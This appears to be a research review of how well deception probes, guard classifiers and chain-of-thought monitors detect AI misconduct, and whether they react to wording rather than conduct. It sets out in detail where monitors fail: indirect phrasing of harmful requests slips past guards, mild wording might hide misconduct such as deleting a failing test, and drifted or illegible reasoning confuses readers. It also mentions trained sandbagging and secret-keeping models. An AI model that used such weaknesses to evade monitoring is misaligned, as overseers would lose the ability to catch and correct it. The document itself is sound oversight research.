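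Even the lower rates may be high for a monitor meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. If the scores of honest answers follow a bell curve, they must shift by about 3.5 standard deviations to raise the flag rate from 1% to 87%, and by about 2 to raise it to 36%. If Gupta and colleagues used the originally released thresholds, the calibration error that Cooney and colleagues found may have inflated all the rates.

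### Oddness or learned features?

The probes flagged nearly all the recited lines but cleared most of the alien's answers. If they reacted only to rare wording, we would expect the opposite. The alien's answer about learning of "a vast territory called Russia" from glowing rectangles is one of the strangest in the set, while any student might offer the recited excuse about the grandmother.

The medieval peasant case is better evidence because both probes scored the same kind of answer from the same model. The answers' rarity alone therefore can't explain why one probe flagged 4% and the other 96%. The probes' training data is a more likely reason, although their thresholds also differ.

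The pattern also doesn't suggest that the probes failed because the model couldn't follow the text. The Spanish translations mostly passed, and the recited lines were in simple English.

The remaining explanation is surface features that the probes learned to associate with deception. Gupta and colleagues suggest role-play, factual errors or topics related to deception. None of these alone fits all the results. The probes mostly did not flag the alien, although it is a role-play character. The peasant's false beliefs rarely triggered the instruction-pair probe, and the paraphrases and translations contained the same kind of lie as the recited lines.

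The choice of tokens may explain some of this. In the printed paraphrase, 41 of the 92 words are the assistant's own commentary on its work, as are 37 of the 91 in the translation. If commentary scores low, it lowers the average for those two answers but not for the recited line, which has none. The tests also scored complete answers, whereas the instruction-pair probe's training data left out the ends of statements, so the probe was never trained on finished falsehoods.

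These tests come only moderately close to testing style. They don't present the same honest content in both ordinary and unusual wording, and the printed alien answer is true, so a probe that detected only falsehood wouldn't have flagged it either. They also include no real lies told in these manners, so there is no hit rate to distinguish a probe that flags too readily from one that can't tell lies from honest answers. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other kinds of probe, other training data or other families of models.

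### Deceptive, improbable or disobedient?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes in different ways and found that the choice of training instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance, both on Gemma 2 9B and on Llama-3.3-70B. The choice of factual statements accounted for less than 5%. They conclude that such probes detect an intent to deceive, but we would see the same result if the probes detected whatever scene or role the instructions evoked.

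Two of their other findings suggest that probes respond to more than intent. The standard instruction-pair probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a true answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The model had been told to protect the company's reputation even if that meant leaving things out, but it admitted that Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

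*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) supports that idea and comes closest to testing whether probes react to improbable text. The researchers retrained both probes on Llama-3.3-70B and measured how often each gave a false answer a higher deception score than a true one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a lower figure means the probe tends to score true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

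| Test | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| True answers from an assistant, false ones from a persona | 0.862 | 0.941 |
| Both answers under the persona's instructions | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| False answer is the more probable one | 0.399 | 0.720 |
| False answer obeys an instruction, true one breaks it | 0.170 | 0.393 |

The personas included conspiracy theorists and flat-earthers. In the first test, a probe could succeed just by recognizing the persona's instructions. The second test removed that shortcut, and the instruction-pair probe did worse than chance.

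For the third test, the researchers showed the model a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made another wrong answer more probable than the right one. A probe that treated improbable text as deceptive would score the right answer as more deceptive than the wrong one. The instruction-pair probe showed a slight tendency to do this, but the role-play probe still usually scored the wrong answer as more deceptive.

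Disobedience had a larger effect. In one example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The true answer, 13, was in round brackets, and the false answer, 11, was in square ones. On such pairs, the instruction-pair probe gave the true answer the higher deception score 83% of the time. Breaking an instruction may also make an answer less probable, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of disobedience from that of low probability. When the researchers trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, it ranked every pair correctly in both the probability and obedience tests. This suggests that the older probes' errors came from associations in their training data.

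This may be compatible with the stress tests by Gupta and colleagues, even though a player of "wrong answers only" in those tests obeys the rules and still sets off the alarm. Von Klinski and colleagues compared two answers under the same kind of prompt, while Gupta and colleagues compared each answer's score with a fixed threshold. A playful or theatrical prompt could raise the scores of all the answers that follow it, and obedience could still affect how those answers rank.

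### When the training labels fit two explanations

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how two deception probes can disagree so sharply about the same peasant. In a simple game, a model has a secret value, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to allies and the opposite to rivals. If researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer always match, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe will track.

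Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that always lied to rivals, so the expected answer differed from the true value in those conversations. A probe trained on conversations with allies followed the expected answer and ranked the true values almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. In another experiment, two probes were both perfect with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

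The game uses single-symbol answers and doesn't involve style. But a similar ambiguity arises if the honest training examples are also plain and factual. The probe might track honesty, plainness or some mixture, and testing it on additional plain examples wouldn't show which.

### Were the honest answers really honest?

Gupta and colleagues count sarcasm and rehearsal as honest because the model isn't trying to fool anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers often can't label examples of deception with confidence. They are most concerned about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A poker player does this when bluffing, while an opossum that plays dead misleads others by reflex. One transcript may not show which of these a model is doing,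 so researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behavior changes with what the listener believes.

Role-play makes labeling harder. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. Gemini described the agent's posture and unblinking eyes in its reply, as if it were writing a novel. The benchmark would label the reply dishonest, but the model may not have intended to mislead anyone.

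An instruction can also change what a model believes. When told it was Qwen, a competing model, Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think it may have been sincerely mistaken.

The probes' training data has these problems too. The instruction-pair probe learned from a model that was pretending to be deceptive. The role-play probe learned to flag a character's lie when the model plays that character, but in the recital test the model plays an actor who is playing the character. Nothing in the training data taught the probe to treat the two differently, so the high false-alarm rate on recited lines may be due as much to the labels as to the probe.

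One solution is to look for statements the model knows are false, whatever its intent. Such statements are easier to produce, although researchers still have to establish what the model believes. By this standard, flags on sarcasm and "wrong answers only" would be correct, and the 87% to 100% would be hit rates. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly count a persona's falsehoods as lies, because users see the same false content either way.

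Another solution is to use cases where the model states its intent to deceive in its chain of thought. Smith and colleagues consider this reasonable for current models, but it can't show whether a detector would catch deception that a model doesn't write down. They accept that probes trained on simple lies might also catch strategic deception, but object that nobody has the examples needed to check.

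A test of style can avoid much of this dispute by using sincere, true statements, because flagging one for its dialect would be a mistake under either definition.

### Probes and new wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed wording more directly in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They added typos to true and false statements, translated them into French or Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then trained probes to separate the true statements from the false ones. On simple statements in their original wording, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B ranked at least 96% of true–false pairs correctly. Performance fell as the wording became less predictable, across four families of models.

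Because these changes keep the meaning, the study comes close to testing style alone. Haller and colleagues also trained each probe on the altered wording, so a lack of training on it can't explain the decline. The model's activations seem to separate truth from falsehood less clearly when the wording is unfamiliar. But the study tested probes for truth, not deception, and it doesn't show whether honest text in odd wording would trigger more false alarms.

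*Rift* (2026) reports contrary results. A deception probe trained only on lies told in English perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the prompts were equally long. The two studies may be compatible, since a deception probe could rely on the model's instructions or role, which stay the same in any language, rather than on whether a particular sentence is true.

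As with the probes that Gao tested, good ranking doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. If all the Russian answers scored much higher than the English ones, the probe could still rank every dishonest Russian answer above every honest one, but the English threshold would flag them all. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims ranked 97.9% of pairs correctly, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

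In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to have distracting habits, such as using double negatives, and these habits caused false alarms in another team's deception probes. The cause may have been the negation rather than the odd style, because earlier research that Natarajan and colleagues cite found that some truth probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

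Probes also miss lies in ordinary wording. Cooney and colleagues trained models to keep secrets, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny them when asked. One model replied that it had no information about the user's gender, as any chatbot might. With lies and honest answers weighted equally, the instruction-pair probe was typically 85% accurate when the researchers prompted models to lie about trivia, but only 52% accurate on the trained models, where guessing would give 50%. It did about as badly when the researchers prompted models to keep the gender secret, so training alone doesn't explain the failure. The ordinary wording may have contributed, but these lies also differed from the trivia lies in subject and purpose.

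## Do monitors that read text react to wording rather than conduct?

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* that monitors reading a model's text often react to local phrases in its reasoning and overlook whether it misbehaved. These monitors can follow the argument and see what the model finally did, so they might do better than activation probes, which can also mistake a manner of speaking for deceit.

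### Eight misleading cues

Yang and colleagues gave six open reasoning models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. There were eight kinds of cue:

- a remark that a Stanford professor favors the answer
- a tick mark beside it
- worked examples that include the same question, wrongly answered
- worked examples whose correct answers all have the same letter
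- a wrong first answer put in the model's mouth
- a metadata field that contains the answer
- a short program that accepts only that answer
- a message that the model has gained unauthorized access to the answer

The study counts a model as misbehaving if it switches to the cued answer and as resisting if it keeps its original answer. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was instructed to look for any kind of misbehavior in the reasoning and the answer.

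The monitor's "over-sensitivity" score was 54.7% for Qwen3-14B and ranged from 30.6% to 58.7% for the other five models. The corresponding score for misbehavior the monitor missed never averaged above 3.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the monitor gives too much weight to details of the reasoning, such as whether it mentions the cue, and too little to whether the model reached a sound answer.

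Their evidence for this explanation is a handful of examples. In one, a model working on a chemistry problem wrote "Wait", considered several reactions and settled on its own answer. The monitor's rationale listed uncertainty and circular thinking as problems. This example comes closest to showing a reaction to style, because many reasoning models write in hesitant self-talk.

In another case, a model's reasoning noted that the metadata disagreed with its analysis and considered whether the metadata was wrong, and the model kept its own answer. The monitor flagged it for relying on the metadata. But the monitor's instructions list reliance on metadata hints as a warning sign, so the monitor may have matched a word in the reasoning to a word in its instructions. In a third case, the monitor's objection was that the model's answer conflicted with the answer key in the short program. The monitor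 had misinterpreted the situation, so different wording might not have helped.

The paper also shows the opposite mistake, in which a model openly relied on the metadata and the monitor excused this as reasonable, so mentioning metadata doesn't always trigger an alarm. Selected examples can't show how common any of these mistakes is. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the researchers did not rewrite a piece of reasoning to see whether the verdict changed.

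### What the over-sensitivity score measures

It would be easy to read 54.7% as the share of honest answers that the monitor flagged, but the score is calculated differently:

over-sensitivity = (share of all answers flagged) × (share of all answers kept)

escape score = (share of all answers not flagged) × (share switched to the cued answer)

Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of answers that were both kept and flagged, but only if the monitor flags kept and switched answers at the same rate. A monitor that did so would be useless for telling them apart. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, keeps its answer on 800 and switches to the cued answer on 200. The table shows three invented monitors that each flag 600 of these answers.

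| Monitor | Kept answers flagged | Switched answers flagged | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Over-sensitivity | Escape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 400 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 50% | 0% | 48% | 8% |
| Random | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 60% | 40% | 48% | 8% |
| Backwards | 600 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 75% | 100% | 48% | 8% |

All three monitors get the same two scores, although one catches every switched answer and another catches none. Even for the random monitor, the over-sensitivity score understates the false-alarm rate because it divides by all 1,000 answers instead of the 800 that the model kept.

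The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often the real monitor flagged answers. The larger models switched to the cued answer about 20% of the time. If that holds for Qwen3-14B, its escape score of 2.28% means the monitor left about 11% of answers unflagged (0.0228 / 0.20) and flagged about 89%. The over-sensitivity score of 54.7% then implies the model kept about 62% of its answers (0.547 / 0.89) and changed the remaining 18% or so to some other option.

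Even if the monitor flagged every answer that changed, it must also have flagged about four in five unchanged answers. The true false-alarm rate was therefore probably well above 54.7%. This is an estimate, because the published scores are averages over different cues and subjects. Some unchanged answers may also have deserved a flag, since a model might originally have chosen the cued answer and then cited the cue to support it.

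A monitor that flags nearly nine answers in ten may be doing so for reasons that have little to do with phrasing. In at least some cases, it was evidently shown the cue as well as the reasoning, so even an honest answer could appear beside what looked like an answer key. Running the monitor on the same questions without cues would show how much of the flagging was due to them.

The over-sensitivity score rises automatically when a model keeps more of its answers. If a monitor flags 80% of everything, a model that keeps 40% of its answers scores 32% and one that keeps 80% scores 64%. Yang and colleagues found that more accurate models had higher scores and took this as a sign that the monitor overlooks sound reasoning, but accurate models keep more of their answers, which raises their scores anyway. This may also explain why Qwen3-14B scored only 24.0% with the unauthorized-access cue, which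 often led models to switch answers.

When Yang and colleagues compared candidate monitors on the same reasoning, GPT-4o mini had the highest over-sensitivity score and GPT-5 nano missed the most misbehavior. So if certain phrases in the reasoning trigger alarms, they don't affect all monitors equally.

### Miss and false-alarm rates on paired answers

AutoMonitor-Bench, the collection of paired answers that Yang and colleagues published in 2026, avoids the problem with the score by reporting both the share of harmless answers that a monitor flags and the share of misbehavior that it misses. Across the 22 monitors tested, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, though the correlation was moderate (−0.54).

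The paper gives detailed results for four of the monitors under different instructions. Under one set, the monitor had to give only a verdict. Under another, it also had to quote evidence from the text. The table shows how the overall results changed when the monitor had to quote evidence. Both d′ (how well the monitor separates misbehavior from harmless answers) and c (negative when the monitor leans toward flagging answers as misbehavior) are calculated from the published rates.

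| Monitor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% → 25% | 32% → 50% | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.05 → −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 13% | 41% → 53% | 1.18 → 1.05 | −0.36 → −0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% → 7% | 36% → 58% | 1.39 → 1.27 | −0.34 → −0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 20% | 39% → 36% | 0.80 → 1.20 | −0.12 → −0.24 |

Asking for evidence made the first three monitors more suspicious without making them better at separating the cases. Only Qwen3-14B improved. (It is a monitor here, but in the 2025 study it was one of the models being monitored.) Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors asked for evidence read too much into text that is easy to quote, such as an explicit mention of something dangerous. If so, the false alarms would come from striking words rather than from what the answer does.

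The results fit this explanation only in part. It predicts large increases in false alarms on safety violations, where incriminating words are easy to find, and small ones on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the evidence is spread through the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 fit this pattern, with its false-alarm rate rising from 47% to 69% on the safety cases and falling from 21% to 15% on the sycophancy cases. But GPT-4o mini's rate rose more on sycophancy (from 25% to 55%) than on safety (from 29% to 37%). Perhaps asking some monitors for evidence biases them toward concluding that misbehavior occurred.

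Some of the apparent false alarms may also be correct. For the safety questions, the benchmark takes the answers it treats as harmless from an older dataset in which people chose the better of two replies to a harmful request, and the better reply may still be harmful.

These rates are a useful baseline, but only for ordinary text, since common chat models wrote most of the answers.

### Rewording the same reasoning

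A more direct approach is to rewrite a text and see whether the monitor's verdict changes. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) did this with six detectors of unfaithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Unfaithful reasoning can conceal misconduct but isn't itself misconduct. Some of the detectors also rely on the model's activations, so the study applies only partly to monitors that read text.

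The researchers started from 750 questions and produced 14,996 pieces of reasoning by paraphrasing, translating and otherwise altering the originals. Five existing detectors changed their verdicts on 29% to 36% of the paraphrases. The researchers' own detector, trained to ignore such changes, changed its verdict on 8%. When the researchers only reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, the existing detectors changed 6% to 9% of their verdicts. Reordering keeps almost all the words, so the contrast suggests that word choice mattered more than order.

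The researchers then looked for features of a rewrite that correlated with a changed verdict. The correlation was 0.234 for a shift in content, 0.187 for word overlap and 0.145 for sentence structure. The correlation for length (0.023) was not statistically significant. These correlations are weak, with content shift accounting for about 5% of the variation in whether a verdict changed (0.234²) and word overlap for about 3%.

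The strongest correlation, between content shift and changed verdicts, suggests that the rewrites didn't always keep the original meaning. The checks established that each rewrite kept its label as faithful or unfaithful, but not that it described the same reasoning. Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the reasoning would inflate the measured instability. A detector may therefore have changed its verdict because a paraphrase said something slightly different.

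Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80% of the instability to randomness in training the detectors, which would leave little for wording to explain. Their figures support this for only one of the six detectors. For the other five, randomness accounts for 27% to 30% of the instability. Even the result for that one detector is doubtful, because randomness supposedly explains a 23% rate of changed verdicts, yet the detector changed only 8% of its verdicts when the steps were reordered.

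Wording probably affects these detectors, but the results don't show whether the changed verdicts were new false alarms or corrections of old ones. The paraphrases also replaced one ordinary wording with another, so they don't test whether the detectors flag unfamiliar wording more often.

### Unpopular tastes and two judges

Gupta and colleagues also tested the effect of oddness by training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 harmless conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music, colors and architecture. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, 150 times each. Earlier research had used these questions to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics.

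A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and the researchers counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. The misaligned share was 3.7% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini judging the same answers. For a second model, trained on factual answers about subjects such as manure and stool samples, the shares were 3.2% and 5.2%.

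The answers were identical, so the judges must account for the gap between 3.7% and 8.0%. The rates also depend on an arbitrary cutoff, and rise to 9.6% and 12.9% if a score of exactly 30 also counts as misaligned. For GPT-4o mini, this small change affects the rate more than switching judges does.

Gupta and colleagues do not establish why the judges found misalignment at all. Learning unusual preferences may have weakened the model's earlier safety training or its general ability, or given it a contrarian character that it then applied to moral questions.

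Alternatively, the judges may have marked down harmless answers for expressing strange opinions. Their instructions may have encouraged this, since they warn that the model might be harmful and stress the importance of catching every harmful case. For comparison, the researchers cite an earlier study in which 4.0% of answers counted as misaligned after a model was trained on misaligned code. Either a preference for ugly buildings can cause about as much misalignment as that training, or the measure partly reflects how odd the answers are.

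Human readers could help settle the question by checking the flagged answers for actual harm. Having the same judges score the model's answers from before the training would also help. Both checks would still test opinions more than style, because an unpopular taste is part of what an answer says. A test of style alone would need to compare the same opinion written in two styles.

### Misconduct in mild wording

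If alarming words raise a monitor's score, mild words should lower it and cause misses. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful user requests. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, which differed in how openly they stated the aim. Two language models and two human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Four text classifiers, known as guards, assessed every version, with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary chats.

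All four guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. The guard that changed most flagged a small minority of the indirect requests but nearly all of the blunt ones. The one that changed least flagged a little over half of the indirect requests and about three quarters of the blunt ones. The model they were protecting was also much more willing to answer the indirect versions, so the guards tended to miss the requests it was more likely to answer.

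Karne also changed a guard's internal state without changing the text. He calculated the average difference in the guard's activations between blunt and indirect requests, then added that difference while the guard read indirect ones. The guard flagged all of the indirect requests that the model would answer, up from about a quarter. A difference calculated only from harmless requests worked nearly as well. This is strong evidence that the guard treats explicitness itself as a sign of harm, because those requests contained no harm to detect.

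Explicitness is partly a matter of style, because a person can ask for the same thing more or less openly. But an indirect request also gives the reader less information. Many people have innocent reasons for asking a vague question, while few people who ask outright for something harmful are innocent. A guard that receives only the request therefore has some reason to be less certain about a vague one, even if it can interpret both kinds.

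The flag rates alone also can't show whether the guards became less suspicious or less able to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Telling which happened would require false-alarm rates for harmless requests at each level of explicitness, but the 1% false-alarm rate comes from ordinary chats. Still, the study comes closer than the others here to changing only the wording. Its main limitation for this question is that it tests users' requests, not a model's conduct. A monitor might similarly overlook a model that describes deleting a failing test as tidying up, but Karne's results don't establish that.

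### When wording is good evidence

Monitors shouldn't ignore wording altogether, because it can carry information about what a model is doing. In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared language-model monitors with simpler classifiers on nine tasks that involve analyzing a model's reasoning or conversation. The monitors were versions of GPT-5.2 given a task description and sometimes a few examples, while the classifiers were trained on many labeled examples of each task.

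One of the classifiers used only word counts. It recorded how often each word appeared, gave less weight to words that appear in most texts, and learned which words went with which label. It had no information about word order, so it couldn't follow an argument. The other three were probes that used the model's activations.

On six of the nine tasks, the best trained classifier beat the best language-model monitor, though on some tasks the best classifier was a probe rather than the one that used word counts. Averaged over the seven main tasks, all four classifiers, including the word-count one, outperformed the language-model monitors on material unlike the classifiers' training data. Ivanova and colleagues advise caution about these averages because they cover only seven tasks.

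One task was to predict whether a model was about to finish reasoning. The researchers trained the classifiers on subjects other than mathematics and tested them on mathematical puzzles. Reasoning near its end tends to be longer, so they also balanced the lengths of the two kinds of example to prevent a classifier from succeeding on length alone. The probes still ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly, while the language-model monitors did worse than guessing on the main measure.

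That measure is the hit rate times the share of negative cases correctly passed, or H × (1 − F), for which random guessing gives 0.25. Half of the cases in this test were positive, but the monitors that gave a confidence score answered yes 93% of the time, so H and F must add up to 1.86. Even if these monitors had ranked the cases perfectly, they would have scored only 0.14 (H = 1 and F = 0.86), which is worse than random guessing.

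The classifiers had a strong bias toward yes, but they also had little ability to tell the cases apart. On the version of the task closer to their training data, they ranked only 60% to 62% of pairs correctly.

On another task, the methods had to predict whether Google's Gemma 3 27B would use a command to shut itself down after users repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong. Before shutting itself down, the model often apologized at length and described itself as broken. A monitor that ignored those words as mere style would lose useful evidence. But the same words might be weak evidence when they come from a model that always apologizes dramatically.

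Most of the nine tasks don't involve misconduct. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, a related paper, covers five tasks, including sycophancy and self-destructive behavior. It reports the same general pattern, in which methods trained on data from each task performed strongly and standard language-model monitors generalized poorly.

Word counts can work well when a model's wording is closely tied to what it does next. The new material in these tasks mostly changed the subject or the prompts, so it didn't test whether a classifier trained on one model's vocabulary would work on a model with a different one. A monitor's reliance on wording becomes a fault when wording no longer predicts conduct, as might happen when a model writes in an unfamiliar style.

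### The four cases

The table fills in the four combinations of style and conduct with the closest available results for monitors that read text.

| | Harmless | Guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | Four monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench flagged 32% to 41% | The same monitors missed 15% to 36%; Karne's guards missed many more indirect requests than blunt ones |
| Unfamiliar style | No false-alarm rate; judges called 3.7% or 8.0% of answers from a model with unpopular tastes misaligned, but some of those answers may have been harmful | No miss rate |

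The 3.7% in the top row and the 32% in the bottom row come from different judges, questions and thresholds, so the difference between them is not evidence about style.

None of these studies varies style alone while holding a model's conduct fixed. Karne held the intent fixed but changed how openly users stated it. Mohammad and colleagues reworded a model's reasoning, which may also have changed some of the content, and their detectors didn't test for misconduct. The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues uses the right kind of monitor but includes no reworded cases.

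Researchers could use AutoMonitor-Bench to make the missing comparison. They could rewrite both answers in each pair in an unfamiliar style, have people check that the meaning and conduct hadn't changed, and run the same monitor with the same instructions on both versions. With 1,505 harmless answers, the test would probably detect a rise in the false-alarm rate from 36% to 41%, even if the analysis didn't pair each rewritten answer with its original. The rewritten answers that contain misbehavior would show whether the monitor had become more suspicious overall or worse at distinguishing misbehavior from harmless conduct.

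## What if a model's reasoning stops reading like ordinary prose?

Most of the unfamiliar wording in the experiments so far came from people or from researchers' rewrites. A reasoning model can also develop an odd style during training, and a monitor that reads its chain of thought would then encounter that style regularly.

### Why the wording can drift

Developers often train reasoning models with rewards that a program can check. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and in the simplest version it earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the expected reward for a question x with the correct answer y as

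π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here π is the model's probability, and the sum runs over every chain of thought z that the model might write. A chain of thought contributes to the reward only by leading to the right answer. If a grammatical sentence and a jumble of fragments lead to that answer equally often, they receive the same reward, so training does not favor the sentence.

A model trained to imitate worked examples also has to make their wording probable. Sullivan and Koller prove that imitation limits how far a model can drift from human language, whereas rewarding only correct answers sets no limit. They expected a model without this limit to drift mainly when it has to discover new behavior, since a model that can already do a task needs to change very little.

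They tested this by training three small models on school math problems, with five runs each of reward training and imitation training per model. To measure readability, they showed other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the answer it was leading to. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning became harder to follow after reward training than after imitation, but Qwen's did not. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, while the other two solved at most 8%. Three models are too few to rule out that some other difference between Qwen and the rest explains the result, and the drift was much milder than the worst examples from large models.

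Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reward training than after imitation. A monitor that has learned one model's odd style may therefore do poorly on another model that had nearly the same training.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But they define drift as distance from what people would write, in both the reasoning and the answers. A correct proof in plain English would count as drift if few people could have found it. So the theorem doesn't show that better reasoning requires stranger wording.

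### What the drift looks like

Some models mix languages as they reason. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its model R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese. Bilingual people do this too, so Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether the switching counts as drift.

Other models write clipped notes. The essay *The unintelligibility is ours* describes how a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, drops verbs and the spaces after commas as its reasoning gets longer. Sullivan and Koller give a milder example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge.

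OpenAI's o3 produced the strangest wording, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". According to the discussion below the essay, researchers found that o3 used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does.

Drift can also change what words mean while the sentences still look normal. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a model working on a problem about dog grooming confused the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog. A monitor might misread such a passage even though its style is familiar.

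### Fourteen models and a rerun

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the readability of 14 models' reasoning, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 4.30, R1-Zero 4.59, and QwQ, a model from the Qwen family, 3.78. All three often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before giving a coherent final response. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Reasoning was harder to read on harder questions and, among models trained the same way, in larger models.

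Jose tested whether the odd passages helped by cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold, and accuracy fell by 53%. But the cut also made the reasoning shorter and may have removed readable steps along with the odd ones. In another test, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with correctness.

R1's weights are public, so many companies run it and sell access. Jose's requests went to one called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot and found its reasoning readable, suspected that Targon's setup was faulty. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same grader and the same 100 difficult science questions, three attempts at each, but sent the requests to another company, Novita.

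| R1 served by | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation | 2.13 | 0.76 |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The post's summary gives the new average as 2.30. No example scored above 5, and only three scored 5, based on things like chemical notation and repetitive explanations. Chance can't plausibly account for the gap between the averages, which would be about nine times its standard error even if the three attempts at each question counted as one. The paper also reported that 29.4% of R1's scores were above 7, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from Jose's data.

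The difference in accuracy suggests that Targon's version was the faulty one. On the questions where Targon's reasoning averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison slightly favors Novita, because questions chosen for a bad first run tend to go better the second time. The overall figures in the table don't have this problem.

Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that some of the paper's claims were unsupported. Jose also said that others had found that the grader gave inflated scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

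So the unreadable text came from one company's deployment of R1, and it was a mistake to describe it as a trait of the model itself. A model's wording depends on the software that runs it and on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. An operator who sets a monitor's threshold using text from one server could get a burst of false alarms about misbehavior after moving the same model to another. Those alarms might still reveal a broken server.

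The rerun is a clean test of what causes strange text because it used the same model and questions. It is weaker evidence of how a monitor reacts to style, since the quality of the answers changed along with the wording and no monitor looked for misconduct.

### Private shorthand, by-product or fault?

A serving fault can't explain every case. DeepSeek itself saw R1-Zero mix languages, and o3's odd words appear in research that OpenAI took part in.

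One view is that strange reasoning is a private shorthand that helps the model. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who worked on the o3 study argues that some words take on new and useful meanings while a model trains on difficult tasks. The odd words were more common when o3 answered science questions than in tests for scheming, so they don't seem to be a way of hiding misconduct. DeepSeek found that penalizing mixed languages slightly reduced performance, which could also suggest that the strange style helps. But a commenter in the same discussion points out that the penalty would also fall on a model that had simply copied a good human solution written in shorthand.

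The essay argues that DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand comes from human writing and is not a compact language the model invented, even though DeepSeek had penalized long reasoning. When V3.2 solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". These abbreviations have fewer letters but use more tokens, because "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each for the model, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. That would be odd for an invented code, but not for an imitation of human notes.

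The essay's other evidence is a typing error. A model wrote 也不知到, a meaningless Chinese phrase, instead of the correct 也不知道. The last characters sound the same, so people who type Chinese by pronunciation easily confuse them. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, so it presumably learned the mistake from people who do.

These examples are good evidence of where the shorthand comes from, but there are few of them, and they come from models whose reasoning remains fairly readable. The essay sets o3 aside as a separate case. Shorthand that imitates human notes can also be hard to follow, just as a colleague's notes can be. But a monitor built on a language model was probably trained on many such notes, so it may follow them better than a person would.

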